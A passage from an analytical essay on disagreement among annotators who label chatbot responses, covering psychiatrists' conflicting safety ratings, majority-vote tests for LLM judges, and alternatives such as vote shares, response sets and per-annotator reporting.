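Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such conflicts. That seems right about the psychiatrists' values but too strong about their ratings. The project could have required a response to include an explicit reminder to score above 2. The psychiatrists might have disliked this rule but could have applied it consistently. The merged score would then have measured compliance with a stated policy, and critics could have argued about the policy itself.

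The psychiatrists also differed in how they used the eight factors. For B, empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. B may have scored both from one overall impression. C's low correlation is less informative, because almost all of C's boundary scores were identical. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so each factor added little information beyond the other.

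### Disagreement about the most dangerous cases

Disagreement was generally larger on the most dangerous topics. The average distance between scores (mean absolute deviation) was 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for responses that risked punishing behaviour related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm first, but in its detailed results disagreement was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations.

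The gap between suicide and ADHD was small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from 0.024 to 0.256. Ten categories form 45 pairs, so the interval is too narrow if the team chose this pair after seeing the results. The finding still matters to anyone checking a safety filter, because merged labels may be least representative where a wrong decision could do the most harm.

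Disagreement also depended on which model wrote the response. On boundaries, the average deviation was 0.921 points for GPT-5 and 0.758 for Grok-4. A panel that agrees reasonably well about one model may agree less about another, so an old agreement figure doesn't guarantee the quality of new labels.

### What a panel of three can establish

The study shows that three qualified psychiatrists can differ consistently after joint training. The team chose them for their different specialities and orientations, which probably increased the disagreement. Each orientation had only one representative, so the study can't show how common each view is. Another psychiatrist who puts safety first might score boundaries as C did.

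The study also cannot fully separate settled views from slips, because each psychiatrist scored every response only once. The interviews took place after the rating, so the psychiatrists may have formed some of their reasons later. The reasons are most convincing where they closely match the scores, as C's do for boundaries.

An intraclass correlation can be low even when annotators' opinions differ little, because it compares their disagreement with the variation between items. It therefore falls when most responses are about equally good. Kappa has the same problem when labels are rare. C's average scores for severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78, close to the end of the scale, which leaves little variation to measure.

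The meaning of those harm scores is also unclear. According to the method description, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results Jafari and colleagues treat a high harm score as more harm and conclude that C saw the responses as both the most dangerous and the least helpful. If 5 was the best score, C saw them as the safest. Whether C was strict on every factor therefore depends on which reading is correct, though the evidence about boundaries does not.

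Psychiatrists also disagree when they diagnose patients: Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of a diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. An annotator has much less to go on in a short text than a psychiatrist has with a patient, so perfect agreement was not a realistic standard for this task.

### When the larger group decides

With more annotators, groups with different standards can form, and the majority label then follows the larger group. *AltRA-Test* warns that a judge that also follows the larger group can pass its test, because the test draws three human labels from the whole pool of annotators and replaces one with the judge's.

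Suppose 70 percent of a large pool of students think a brief answer is enough, and 30 percent want every answer to mention exceptions. The two groups give opposite labels on 40 percent of answers and the same label on the rest. Students within each group always agree, and each group uses the two labels equally often.

| Panel | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Three students | 0.66 |
| Two students and a judge that follows the larger group | 0.73 |
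| Two students and a judge that follows the smaller group | 0.51 |

Here the test allows alpha to fall by up to 0.03. The judge that follows the larger group raises alpha, so it passes easily given enough answers, even though it contradicts every member of the smaller group on 40 percent of answers. The judge that follows the smaller group fails, although it applies that group's standard perfectly.

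Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. The test gives the right result if the university has decided that brief answers are enough. But if the students who want exceptions are those with visas or disabilities, for whom exceptions matter most, the group has a reason to look at their ratings separately.

*AltRA-Test* offers a version of its test for this case, run separately within each group. The judge that follows the larger group would then fail among the students who want exceptions. But each answer needs at least three labels from each group, so two groups require six students per answer, and a panel of three is too small. The researchers must also know which group each student belongs to.

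### The case for one label

Many uses of a judge do need a single answer for each item. A filter either shows a response or blocks it, and a benchmark usually has to count an answer as right or wrong. *AltRA-Test* makes this argument for its main test, saying that most projects use annotations to train or evaluate models, which takes one target per item, so what matters is what the annotators have in common. It treats the study of different perspectives as a separate goal.

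Much disagreement is also noise, so low agreement alone is not evidence that people have good reasons to differ. Annotators forget rules, misread texts and get tired. The earlier examples of miscounted basketball scores and confusion between "unknown" and "not observed" had nothing to do with values. Treating every such disagreement as a perspective to preserve would make the reference worse.

This is a strong defence of merging, but it doesn't remove the need to choose a standard. If A and C rated a filter for a mental health service, someone would have to decide whether a response without an explicit reminder should reach users. With a majority vote, that decision depends on who happens to be on the panel. The service's clinical lead could instead decide openly and put the decision in the instructions.

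How much this matters depends on how many items are split. If the three students split on 5 of 100 answers, choosing the other label for all five could change the judge's raw agreement by at most 5 percentage points. If they split on 40, agreement could change by up to 40 points, and the group should find out why they disagree before relying on the result. Even a few splits can matter if they are concentrated in one topic or one of the systems being compared.

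### Alternatives to a single label

The simplest alternative is to keep the vote shares, which can distinguish judges that a majority vote treats as equal. Suppose people's votes on three labels split 60, 30 and 10 percent. One judge gives the labels probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent, and another gives 50, 40 and 10 percent. Both favour the majority label, but the second judge's probabilities are closer to the vote shares.

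However, three votes are too few to measure that range well. If two of three students accept an answer, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of all similar students who would accept it runs from 21 to 94 percent. Averages over many items are more precise, but simulations with large panels have shown that a reliable share for each item takes far more annotators. And if annotators had to choose a single label, we can't tell from the vote shares which other labels they would have accepted.

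Asking annotators for all reasonable labels addresses that problem. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this may even be easier than forcing a choice when the question is yes-or-no. More options make it harder for annotators and complicate the analysis. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets. One collection had only eight ratings per summary, so the team reduced its five-point scales to two categories to get stable estimates.

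A group doesn't have to collect response sets for every item. Guerdan and colleagues also used 200 pairs of ratings, each consisting of a forced choice and a response set, to estimate the relationship between the two. They then applied that estimate to the remaining forced choices. This shortcut assumes that the relationship is the same for all items, which is doubtful if some topics are much more contentious than others.

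Accepting several labels also makes the test easier. If the students find both labels reasonable for 40 of 100 answers, any judge gets those 40 right, and one that guesses at random will score about 70 percent overall. Annotators who accept everything to save time make it easier still. The group should report how many answers had more than one accepted label, and how often the judge agreed with the annotators on the rest.

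A "cannot decide" option is simpler, but it can mean the annotator lacks information, finds both labels defensible, or doesn't want to think about a difficult case. Separate options for "needs more context" and "either label is reasonable" are more useful. The group also has to decide what to do with these items. Dropping them leaves an easier sample, while keeping them as an extra label means the judge needs the same option. Combining them with another label loses the information again, as in the toxicity ratings, where nobody can tell from the combined category who thought a comment was harmless and who found it hard to say.

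Reporting results by group takes more ratings, because each group needs enough annotators and items for a useful estimate. It makes most sense when researchers have a reason to expect a difference before they see the labels. For example, Jafari and colleagues report that demographic factors predicted disagreement about safety in the DICES chatbot conversations. Searching many possible groups afterwards will turn up some differences by chance. Researchers with only three annotators can at least report the judge's agreement with each person separately, which needs no extra ratings. This would make it easy to spot a judge that agreed with A's boundary scores but not with C's.

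Finally, researchers can release every annotator's original ratings, with a code for each person and any written reasons. This takes almost no extra work and lets others check whether one person was consistently strict or compare the judge with a minority view. Jafari and colleagues released their experts' ratings along with the models' responses. The main risk is to privacy, since a reader who knows the specialities of three psychiatrists may be able to work out who they are. Annotators should know about the release before they start, and researchers may have to leave out personal details that would help explain the disagreements.
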